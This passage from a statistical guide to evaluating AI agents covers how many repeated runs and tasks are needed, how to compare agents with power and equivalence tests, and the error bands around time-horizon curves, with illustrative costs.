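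Repeats help more when an agent is inconsistent on many tasks. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, a GPT agent and a Claude agent attempted 20 tasks three times each and succeeded in 55% of runs. The within-task variance was 0.125, about half the total, so r was about 0.5. Mustahsan and colleagues ran up to 64 repeats per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search, and found r values from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly 7% of the time. On the same questions, GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and had an r of 0.63.

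These comparisons also mean that a benchmark has no single value of r. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for one agent to 46% for another on the same 50 tasks. This share can also change between rounds of repeats for the same agent. Claude Sonnet's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another.

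The LeetCode models ran at a fairly low sampling temperature, which probably raised r, because temperature controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeats. For example, suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is still 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce any of it. Changing the temperature also means that the evaluator measures a different agent from the one people will use.

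For planning, 0.7 is a reasonable first guess for r, but there is little evidence on tasks that take a person several days. A pilot with two or three repeats per task can improve the guess. Zhou and colleagues used such a pilot on half of their problems to predict r on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1. That took around 50 problems, and a pilot on ten long tasks would be much less accurate.

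### The best number of repeats

When new tasks cost money, repeats can be worth buying even at a high r, because they spread the cost of a task over more runs. Let c be the cost of building a task and k the cost of a run. A design with M tasks and N repeats costs M(c + Nk), so a fixed budget buys budget/(c + Nk) tasks. Putting this number into the variance formula gives

variance × budget = (B + W/N)(c + Nk) = Bc + Wk + BkN + Wc/N

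The terms Bc and Wk don't depend on N. BkN grows with the number of repeats because the money spent on them can't buy tasks, while Wc/N falls because repeats average out the luck of individual runs. The product of these two terms is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for N gives

best number of repeats = √( (c / k) × (W / B) )

The ratio W/B equals (1 − r)/r. At the illustrative prices, a task costs 20 times as much as a run. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, W/B is 2 and the best number of repeats is √40, or about six. If r is 0.7, the best number of repeats is about three.

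Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In a cluster randomized trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as the patients of one clinic, to a treatment. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* points out that recruiting another group can cost far more than recruiting another patient. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* uses the formula for the best group size to choose how many times to measure each patient. If each patient costs 60 and each measurement costs 10, the formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. The whole trial costs 8,400 with four measurements per patient, 8,640 with three and 12,180 with one.

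In that example, a design near the best one costs only slightly more. The same is true for AI agents, as the next table shows for an evaluator who wants a standard error of 5 points and expects an average success rate of 50%. The table includes the illustrative costs of both tasks and runs.

| Repeats per task | Tasks needed, r = 1/3 | Total cost, r = 1/3 | Tasks needed, r = 0.7 | Total cost, r = 0.7 |
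|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1,050,000 | 100 | $1,050,000 |
| 2 | 67 | $737,000 | 85 | $935,000 |
| 3 | 56 | $644,000 | 80 | $920,000 |
| 6 | 45 | $585,000 | 75 | $975,000 |
| 10 | 40 | $600,000 | 73 | $1,095,000 |

An evaluator who doesn't know r can safely choose anything from three to six repeats at these prices. For the same precision, three repeats cost 10% more than six if r is 1/3, and six cost 6% more than three if r is 0.7. A single run per task costs 79% more than six if r is 1/3.

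The best number of runs per task falls when several agents share the tasks. If ten agents attempt each new task, each agent's share of the building cost is $1,000, the cost of two runs. The best number is then two under the even spread and one at r = 0.7. It also falls when runs are very expensive. At $10,000 a run, the highest price paid in METR's speedrun study, a run costs as much as a new task, and one run per task is again best at r = 0.7.

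If unused tasks are available, c is zero and the evaluator should run each task once. For a fixed total number of runs, W/(MN) is the same however the evaluator divides them, so only increasing M reduces the variance. With 120 runs and an average success rate of 50%, one run on each of 120 tasks gives a standard error of 4.6 points. Six runs on each of 20 tasks give 7.5 points at r = 1/3 and 9.7 at r = 0.7. Single runs still allow a valid interval for the wider class of tasks, because the spread of outcomes across tasks includes both kinds of variance. But single runs can't separate the two kinds, so an evaluator who needs to estimate r should repeat at least some of the tasks.

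This rule applies only while there are unused tasks. An evaluator who has used every suitable long task and can't wait for new ones must either pay for repeats or accept the current precision. The evaluator can use the effective sample size to work out the most that repeats could help. With 20 tasks and an r of 0.7, no number of repeats brings the standard error below about 9.4 points.

These calculations all use the same number of repeats for every task. An evaluator can sometimes do better by repeating some tasks more than others, as a later section on adding runs in stages explains.

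### Task families

The formulas so far assume that each new task is drawn independently from the class of work. But evaluators often build tasks in families, because a second version of a task takes less work to build than a new one. An agent that can fix one bug in a code base may well be able to fix another, so a second task from the same family adds less information than an unrelated one would.

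Families add a third level to the variance. With G families of equal size, it becomes

variance of the average = F/G + B/M + W/(MN)

F is the variance between families, and B is now only the variance between tasks in the same family. Extra tasks from existing families don't shrink F/G, just as extra repeats don't shrink B/M. The best-repeats formula also gives the best number of tasks per family, with three substitutions. The fixed cost of starting a family replaces the cost of a task, and the full cost of adding one more task to the family, including its runs, replaces the cost of a run. The variance ratio becomes the variance of observed success rates among tasks in the same family, divided by F.

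METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, or about three tasks per family. Suppose all the families were the same size and results on two tasks from the same family had a correlation of 0.5. The 228 tasks would be as informative as about 117 unrelated ones. Unequal family sizes would reduce that number further.

Ignoring families can make an interval far too narrow. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%. Because the increase varies so much, evaluators have to calculate it from the data. Miller adds up each family's deviations from the overall average, squares each sum and adds the squares together.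 He then takes the square root of that total and divides it by the number of tasks to get the standard error.

METR also reduces the influence of large families on its curves. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This stops a single large family from dominating the fit, but the evaluator still needs an interval that allows for correlation within families. Nguyen and Fithian treat the 79 families as the independent units when they calculate their own intervals.

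### When a fixed set of tasks is the target

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know how the agent performs on the tasks being tested. For example, a company may want to check that a new version of its agent still handles the same 20 recurring jobs, or a contract may list the tasks that an agent has to complete. NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the tested tasks "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider class of tasks "generalized accuracy".

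For a fixed set of tasks, between-task variance does not add to the error, because the tasks are not sampled. The variance of the average is W/(MN), which enough repeats can make as small as the evaluator likes. If 20 tasks have an average success rate of 50% and an r of 0.7, running each six times gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for that set. The same 120 runs give a standard error of 9.7 points for the wider class of tasks. A report should state whether its standard error applies to the fixed set or the wider class.

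Pooling the runs is wrong here too, but this time it makes the intervals too wide, because it counts the differences between tasks as noise. In the LeetCode experiment, it typically made intervals for the fixed set about twice as wide as necessary. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* provides a direct check, because its coding agent attempted all 128 tasks in two separate sessions of 512 runs. Based on the within-task variance, the two success rates should typically differ by 1.4 points, and they actually differed by 1.2 points.

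If repeats always agree, one run per task gives the exact score for a fixed set of tasks, but the evaluator needs some repeats to find out whether they agree. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes spending most of the budget on covering every task and the rest on checking agreement. In its example, the target is the average score over five planned runs of each of 880 coding tasks, or 4,400 runs, and the budget covers only 1,100. The method runs every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. The interval around the estimated average can be narrower when fewer of these pairs disagree.

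The method was tested by sampling from recorded results of 16 model configurations. For 15 of the 16, its 95% intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs picked at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The guarantee covers only the planned runs of these tasks, so the narrower interval doesn't apply to new tasks.

Some targets lie between a fixed set and an unlimited class. If a firm has 40 recurring long jobs and tests its agent on 20 of them at random, the between-task term, B/M, is about half as large as usual, because only the other 20 jobs remain uncertain.

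### Uncertainty that more tasks don't remove

The formulas above apply to one model in one scaffold. Ranking the underlying models adds another source of uncertainty, because a different scaffold could change the order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from existing benchmarks.

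They measured the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the models, and the rest comes from the particular tasks and scaffolds in the evaluation. For one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = S / (S + T/tasks + A/scaffolds + E/(tasks × scaffolds))

S is the variance in the models' underlying ability. T reflects how much the models' relative performance depends on the task, A reflects how much it depends on the scaffold, and E reflects the remaining noise. With unlimited tasks, the terms containing T and E vanish, but A/scaffolds stays the same. The nine leaderboard benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each.

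On those nine benchmarks, model rankings had reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised them by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model plus a scaffold, already had reliabilities of 0.94 or more. A firm that has settled on both its model and its scaffold can therefore ignore this problem and spend its money on tasks.

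Hardy and colleagues also looked at spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks. A model may do unusually well on one benchmark for reasons that don't carry over to other work. Using several benchmarks averages out this advantage, which adding tasks from the same benchmark doesn't do. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine from the leaderboard.

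This result is about ranking models across varied kinds of work, so adding customer service tasks wouldn't necessarily improve an estimate of how often an agent finishes eight-hour software jobs. The projection also assumes that adding a benchmark has no setup cost, which is unrealistic for long tasks. Repeated runs were rare in the data, so the study isn't enough to determine how many repeats to run.

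An evaluator who wants to compare models in general may do better to pay for a second scaffold than for more tasks. At the illustrative prices, running one model once on 20 existing tasks with another scaffold costs $10,000, the same as building one new task.

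## How many runs detect a large or a small difference

Comparing two agents takes more runs than measuring either one to the same precision, because luck affects both scores. Suppose one agent succeeds in 5 of 10 runs and another in 8 of 10. If both have a true success rate of 65%, a gap of three or more successes still appears in about a quarter of such comparisons. The 20 runs cost $10,000 at the illustrative price and provide little evidence about which agent is better.

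### False alarms and power

In a significance test, the evaluator assumes that both agents have the same true success rate and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value is below 5%, the evaluator declares a difference. With this threshold, the evaluator wrongly declares a difference in 5% of comparisons between equally good agents. The test is two-sided if a gap in either direction counts.

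*Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The usual target is 80%, so the test will miss, on average, one in five real differences of that size.

Let the true success rates be p1 and p2, with n independent runs per agent. The variances of the two observed rates add up, so the observed gap has a variance of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n, and its standard error is the square root of that. A two-sided 5% test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, luck would put the observed gap below the line half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

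n per agent = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.80, calculated before rounding. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives 10.5 as the equivalent factor for 90% power, so missing only one real difference in ten takes a third more runs.

| True success rates | Runs per agent | Cost of runs for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | $36,000 |
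| 50% and 60% | 385 | $385,000 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 | $1,560,000 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 | $430,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs. A five-point difference in success rate takes fewer runs to detect between 90% and 95% than between 50% and 55%, because outcomes vary less when nearly all runs succeed. The difference also matters more at the higher rates, since the better agent fails half as often as the other.

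A test on 50 independent sessions in each month would have had about 70% power to detect the rise from 23% to 46% in OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours. When runs share tasks, n must be the effective sample size from the previous section.

### Very large differences need an exact test

If one agent succeeds 10% of the time and the other 90%, the formula gives three runs per agent, but three runs each can never produce a significant result. The most extreme result is that one agent fails all three runs and the other succeeds in all three. There are 20 ways to distribute three successes over six runs, all equally likely if the agents are equally good, and two of them give every success to one agent. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

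This calculation is Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements instead of relying on the bell curve. With four runs per agent, a perfect split gives a p-value of 2/70, or 3%, but these two agents produce a perfect split only 43% of the time. Power reaches 80% at seven runs per agent, more than twice the formula's answer. Before that, it falls from 74% with five runs to 66% with six, because the set of results that count as significant changes in jumps.

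At $500 a run, the seven runs per agent cost $7,000 in total, so the correction is cheap. It matters less as the gap between the agents' success rates narrows. To distinguish a 50% success rate from an 80% one, a variant of the formula in *Statistical primer* gives 39 runs per agent, and Fisher's test needs about 45.

Fisher's test also suits rare failures. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and counted the runs that failed to deliver a usable result within the rules. A larger model failed in 12 of 156 runs and a smaller one in 6 of 156. Although the larger model failed twice as often, the p-value was 22%.

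### Running both agents on the same tasks

When both agents attempt the same tasks, neither can benefit from an easier set. How many tasks this saves depends on how consistently the tasks that are hard for one agent are also hard for the other.

Suppose both agents attempt the same M tasks, N times each. As before, B is the variance of an agent's true success rate across tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Let ρ be the correlation between the two agents' true success rates, so that ρ is 1 if they find exactly the same tasks hard and 0 if their difficulties are unrelated. Across tasks, the difference between the agents' true rates has a variance of B + B − 2ρB, or 2B(1 − ρ). Luck in the runs is separate for each agent and adds 2W/N. Averaging over M tasks gives

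variance of the average difference = [2B(1 − ρ) + 2W/N] / M

For separate task sets, ρ is zero. The number of tasks needed is 7.85 times the part in square brackets, divided by the square of the gap.

Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, and that ρ is 0.8. With six repeats, the part in brackets is 0.089 for shared tasks and 0.222 for separate ones. Detecting a ten-point difference then takes about 70 shared tasks, compared with 175 separate tasks for each agent. At the illustrative prices, tasks and runs together cost $1.12 million for the shared design and $4.55 million for the separate one.

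The next table adds the case where the intraclass correlation r is 0.7, the planning value from the previous section. The even spread corresponds to r = 1/3.

| Repeats per task | r | Separate tasks per agent | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 393 | 288 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 175 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 393 | 173 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 295 | 75 |

(The 393 differs slightly from the 385 in the first table because this calculation treats both agents as averaging about 50%.)

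Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces only the between-task variance, so it saves more runs when r is high. It also makes repeats more useful, because luck in the runs accounts for more of the remaining variance. When ρ is 0.8 and a new task costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of repeats per agent rises from about six to ten under the even spread, and from three to about five when r is 0.7. If there are plenty of unused tasks, one run per agent on each is still best.

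Miller described this approach for language models in 2024, including the sample-size formula and a version that accounts for task families. One worked example uses 1/9 for 2B(1 − ρ), but the correct value is 1/12 when success rates are evenly spread and the correlation is 0.5, as the example assumes. With this correction, detecting a three-point difference without run-to-run noise takes about 727 questions instead of 969. In another example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten should lower the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8, but Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the 13.2 and 7.5 figures.

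*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's own score. Giving both models the same questions, rather than separate sets, therefore roughly halved the variance of the difference. By this rule, detecting a ten-point difference near 50% takes about 196 shared tasks with one run per agent on each, which falls between the table's two figures for single runs.

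Wang also found that run-to-run noise usually exceeds the between-question noise that remains after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the observed gap between two models scoring around 50% must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points when each model's answers are also averaged over many attempts. A true gap equal to one of these thresholds would go undetected half the time, and an 80% chance of detection requires a true gap about 1.4 times as large.

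These models resembled one another, and most of the questions were short. Two agents with different scaffolds may differ more in which long tasks are hard for them, so ρ is worth estimating from a pilot before building 70 tasks on the assumption that it is 0.8.

With one run per agent on each shared task, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks on which the agents disagree. If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. If they disagree on six tasks and all six favour the same agent, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. With five, it is 6%. Two agents that disagree on fewer than six tasks therefore can't produce a significant result at the 5% level, however many tasks they run. The *evalci* software library for comparing evaluation results (Chandrahas, 2026) uses this exact calculation for fewer than 25 disagreements and an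 approximation for 25 or more.

### Small improvements on a large benchmark

Developers often announce improvements of two or three points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested whether scores are stable enough to support such claims. It combined three models, two scaffolds and two sampling temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, for a total of 60,000 runs.

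For a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the inference software still led to different tokens. The agents usually diverged within the first 1% of a run.

The paper recommends estimating an agent's score from several runs per task and choosing the number with a power calculation. It calculates that at the typical standard deviation, each agent needs nine runs per task to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. The paper calls one pass through all 500 tasks a "run", so nine of its runs are 4,500 runs as counted here. At $500 per run, that would cost $4.5 million for two agents.

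This calculation includes only run-to-run noise, so it applies only to whether one agent is better on these 500 tasks. It is harder to establish that the agent is better at software repair in general. One of the combinations averaged 34% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that about half the variance of a single run came from differences between tasks. If it were compared with a similar agent and ρ were 0.8, the smallest detectable difference would be about 2.7 points even with unlimited repeats of the 500 tasks, so detecting a two-point improvement in general skill would take more tasks.

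The spread of the ten total scores also gives an imprecise estimate of run-to-run noise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 tasks run five times each, estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on individual task outcomes. An evaluator planning a long-task comparison should therefore keep the outcome of every run and calculate W task by task.

### What too few runs do to a comparison

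An underpowered comparison usually misses a real difference. When it does detect one, it tends to overestimate its size, because only an unusually large observed gap can reach statistical significance.

Suppose an evaluator runs each agent 36 times, enough to detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 80%, but the true rates are 50% and 60%. The test then has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference. The observed gap must be at least about 23 points to be significant, more than twice the true gap. Significant results show an average gap of 29 points, and about one in 57 favours the worse agent. If evaluators publish only significant results, they will overstate the ten-point difference almost threefold on average.

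Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often small comparisons go wrong by running six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task. They compared every set of three runs from one combination with every set of three from another that used the same model. In 28% to 44% of these comparisons, the weaker combination had the higher average. From the gaps between agents in their data, they estimated that telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, or $39,000 to $113,000 at the illustrative price. They caution that they chose the gaps after seeing the results, which makes the gaps look larger and the required number of runs smaller. A planned comparison should base its number of runs on the smallest difference that would change the decision.

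A comparison of single runs can miss even a well-established difference. A larger model beat a smaller one by seven standard errors over about 150 runs of each, but the smaller model did better in 28% of comparisons between single runs. All of these runs were on the same task, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

An agent that succeeds in 50 of 100 runs has a Wilson interval of 40% to 60%, and one that succeeds in 65 of 100 has an interval of 55% to 74%. The intervals overlap, but the difference is significant (p = 0.03). *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as a common misinterpretation the belief that overlapping intervals mean there is no significant difference.

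Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference, because it adds the standard errors as if both estimates were at the extremes of their intervals at once. When the standard errors are equal, the intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart. Variances add, so the standard error of the difference is only 1.41 times that of each estimate, and the difference becomes significant at 2.77 standard errors. *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure*, a medical review, used 84% intervals for visual comparison, which stop overlapping at about this distance. This works only for separate samples. When agents share tasks, their individual intervals ignore the correlation ρ between their results, so the evaluator should report an interval for the difference.

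*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one. A study's power helps to separate these cases. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested whether agents discriminate when making decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. For lending and triage, the design would have detected an effect of 0.8 standard deviations nine times in ten. Finding no significant effect in those two areas was therefore good evidence against effects that large, but weak evidence against effects of 0.5 standard deviations.

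### Testing that two agents are equivalent

A firm may want to switch to a cheaper agent if it is about as reliable as the current one. To test this, it first chooses a margin, for example 10 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest difference that would matter. The firm then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One has to rule out that the new agent is worse by 10 points or more, and the other that it is better by 10 points or more. Passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely within the margin. (If only a drop in reliability matters, the first test is enough.)

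For two agents that are truly equal, 80% power takes

n per agent = 8.56 × (variance of one pair's difference) / margin²

If the agents run on separate tasks and each succeeds 50% of the time, the variance of the difference between a pair of runs, one from each agent, is 0.5. A margin of 10 points then takes 428 runs per agent, which cost $428,000 for both agents. A margin of 5 points takes about 1,710 runs per agent and $1.71 million. If the agents share tasks and run once on each, the variance is the share of tasks on which they disagree. If they disagree on 22% of tasks, a margin of 10 points takes about 188 shared tasks and costs $188,000. If the agents differ slightly, the number of runs rises steeply, because the true difference uses up part of the margin.

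*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of this kind for checking that a compressed model still matches the original. The tables use a factor of 6.18 instead of 8.56, which gives each one-sided test 80% power. But two equal models then have only a 60% chance of passing both tests, because the estimate can be too far off in either direction. Singh's typical requirement of 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, should therefore be about 3,000.

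Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none included a numerical margin for equivalence stated in advance. Models with equal average scores can also behave differently. In 145 comparisons from public records, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. A firm that replaces an agent may therefore keep the same overall success rate but find that some jobs which used to work now fail.

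A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports significant differences between the languages for four models in paired tests, with gaps of at most 4.8 points. An equivalence test with a margin of 10 points also passed for all four, which shows that the gaps, though not zero, are small.

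### What many comparisons do to false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. An evaluator who compares two equally good agents on 20 unrelated groups of tasks has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Ranking nine agents involves 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good, about two of those would be false alarms on average.

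The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest p-value with 5%/36, the next smallest with 5%/35 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant, which suits a first screening of many agents.

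Chandrahas used Holm's method to correct for all 36 pairwise comparisons between nine models' published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas couldn't use a paired test, which might have shown that some of these gaps were significant.

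With a Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons, the factor of 7.85 rises to about 16.3, so detecting the difference between 50% and 60% takes about 800 runs per agent instead of 385. Differences are even harder to detect when results are split into many small groups. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, had 216 combinations of agents, behaviour and setting. After correction, 40 runs of a single combination were too few to reliably detect an effect below 40 points. Pooling results across agents and settings made effects of 2 to 3 points detectable.

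With long tasks, it is usually best to choose one or two comparisons beforehand and treat the rest as exploratory. The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluator looked at, including those left out of the report. Checking results repeatedly as they come in and stopping at the first significant gap also causes more false alarms, so evaluators who do this need the methods in the section on adding runs in stages.

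### The smallest difference a fixed budget can detect

Often the budget is fixed and the useful question is what it can reveal. Turning the formula around gives

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × standard error of the difference

The next table applies this to two agents with success rates near 50%, at $500 a run. Each agent attempts every task once. The last column assumes an r of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.8. Neither column includes the cost of building tasks.

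| Cost of runs for both agents | Runs per agent | Separate tasks | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 60 | 26 points | 17 points |
| $200,000 | 200 | 14 points | 9 points |
| $600,000 | 600 | 8 points | 5 points |
| $2,000,000 | 2,000 | 4 points | 3 points |

If a firm would switch agents only for an improvement of 20 points, spending $60,000 to test both agents on the same tasks is enough. If it would switch for five points, the result at that budget will probably be inconclusive or exaggerated.

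The number of available tasks can be a tighter limit than the budget. With only 20 shared tasks and the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference stays at about 17 points or more, however many times each task is repeated.

The benefit of repeating runs depends on how much their results vary, which evaluators often don't know. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured changes in a benchmark score over 27 independent series in which a language model revised its own scaffold. The design could detect an average change of about 6.4 points, or 6.7 with an allowance for the small sample. Unlimited repeats would lower the 6.4-point threshold only to 5.9 if run-to-run noise had a standard deviation of 4 points, but to 2.1 if the standard deviation were 8 points.

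It is also easy to overestimate how sensitive an experiment will be. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with the equivalent of 400 to 550 independent runs per condition. An earlier draft said it could detect differences of 4 to 5 points, but the corrected figure is 8 to 10. The authors now estimate that their 5-point equivalence margins would require about 1,500 effective pairs. A simple safeguard is to simulate the planned comparison a few thousand times, with the actual numbers of tasks and repeats, and count how often the test finds the difference.

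Results from completed benchmarks show how much the number of runs needed depends on the agents being compared. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public records to see how many tasks an evaluator would have needed to reach the full benchmark's verdict on which of two agents was better. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and at most a quarter of comparisons left undecided. Meeting these limits took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. After a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, wrong verdicts were rare, but 94% of comparisons were still undecided.

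On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, even 95% of the tasks were not enough to determine which agent was ahead when any lead counted, however small. To determine whether one agent led by more than 5 points, 55% of the tasks were enough, and for a lead of more than 10 points, 35% were enough. These percentages apply to comparing agents on each benchmark's own tasks, so an evaluator who wants to know how they compare on other tasks still needs the larger numbers in the tables above.

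## How wide the band around a whole curve is, and where to place the runs

A suite with tasks from one minute to 30 hours long has few runs at any one length. Fitting a curve lets an evaluator use all the runs to estimate the success rate at each length, but this works only if the assumed shape of the curve is about right.

### The logistic curve and the error in its horizon

Let x be the base-2 logarithm of task length, so that adding 1 to x doubles the length, and let H be the logarithm of the 50% time horizon. The logistic curve is

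p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(H − x)))

The curve is a straight line when the log-odds of success are plotted against doublings of task length. Each doubling lowers the log-odds by b, the slope. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success, so they are 0 when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%.

A slope of 0.6 is realistic. It puts the 80% horizon 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or at about a fifth of its length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, found about the same ratio. OpenAI's October success rates of 46% and 35% imply a shallower slope of about 0.46. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the straight line used earlier.

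To find the error in H, start with what each run contributes. A run with success probability p carries information p(1 − p) about the log-odds at its task length. Let W be the sum of p(1 − p) over all runs, let m be the average of x weighted by p(1 − p), and let S be the sum of p(1 − p)(x − m)², which measures how widely the informative runs spread over task lengths. The fit estimates the log-odds at m with a variance of 1/W and the slope with a variance of 1/S, and the two errors are uncorrelated. At the horizon, H − m doublings away, the error in the slope counts H − m times over, so the log-odds there have a variance of 1/W + (H − m)²/S. Dividing by the slope converts an error in log-odds into an error in doublings:

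standard error of H = (1/b) × √( 1/W + (H − m)² / S )

Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6, and an evaluator makes 20 independent runs at each of three lengths: 2, 8 and 32 hours. The success rates are 77%, 50% and 23%, so W is 12.1. The weighted mean length equals the eight-hour horizon, so the second term is zero. The standard error is 0.48 doublings, and a 95% interval extends 0.94 doublings each way, a factor of about 1.9. The interval therefore runs from roughly 4 to 15 hours. At $500 a run, the 60 runs cost $30,000. Making 240 runs would cost $120,000 and reduce the factor to about 1.4.

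The same 60 runs measure the 80% horizon, which is 1.6 hours for this agent, much less precisely. The formula, with the logarithm of this horizon in place of H, gives an uncertainty of a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The uncertainty is this large because the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings from the weighted mean length and the slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.97.

Independent runs here are runs on 60 different tasks. Repeated runs of one task usually give the same result, so an evaluator who repeats tasks needs more runs for the same precision. If the intraclass correlation is 0.7 among tasks of similar length, running each task six times requires 45 tasks and 270 runs.

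### Why near-certain outcomes say little

Suppose the evaluator doesn't know whether an agent's horizon is 4 hours or 16. With a slope of 0.6, the agent would succeed on 8-hour tasks 35% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, so a few dozen runs would probably be enough to tell which is right. On 7.5-minute tasks, it would succeed 95% of the time in the first case and 98.5% in the second, and most batches of a few dozen runs would look much the same in both.

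The factor p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success, measures how much a run helps to locate the agent's horizon. It is 0.25 for tasks at the horizon, 0.08 for tasks a sixteenth as long and 0.03 for tasks a sixty-fourth as long. Tasks far above the horizon are as uninformative as those far below it, because the agent almost always fails them. A suite of hundreds of tasks can therefore have only a few dozen that help to locate a given agent's horizon.

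The worst case is a suite with no tasks above the horizon. The next table assumes ten independent tasks per doubling of length, starting from very short tasks, with one run per task and a slope of 0.6. For comparison, METR's 228 tasks cover nearly 17 doublings, from one second to about 30 hours, or about 14 tasks per doubling, counting tasks in the same family as independent.

| Longest tasks in the suite | 95% interval for the 50% horizon | 95% interval for the 80% horizon |
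|---|---|---|
| 4 times the 50% horizon | factor of 2.0 either way | factor of 2.0 either way |
| 2 times | 2.4 | 2.1 |
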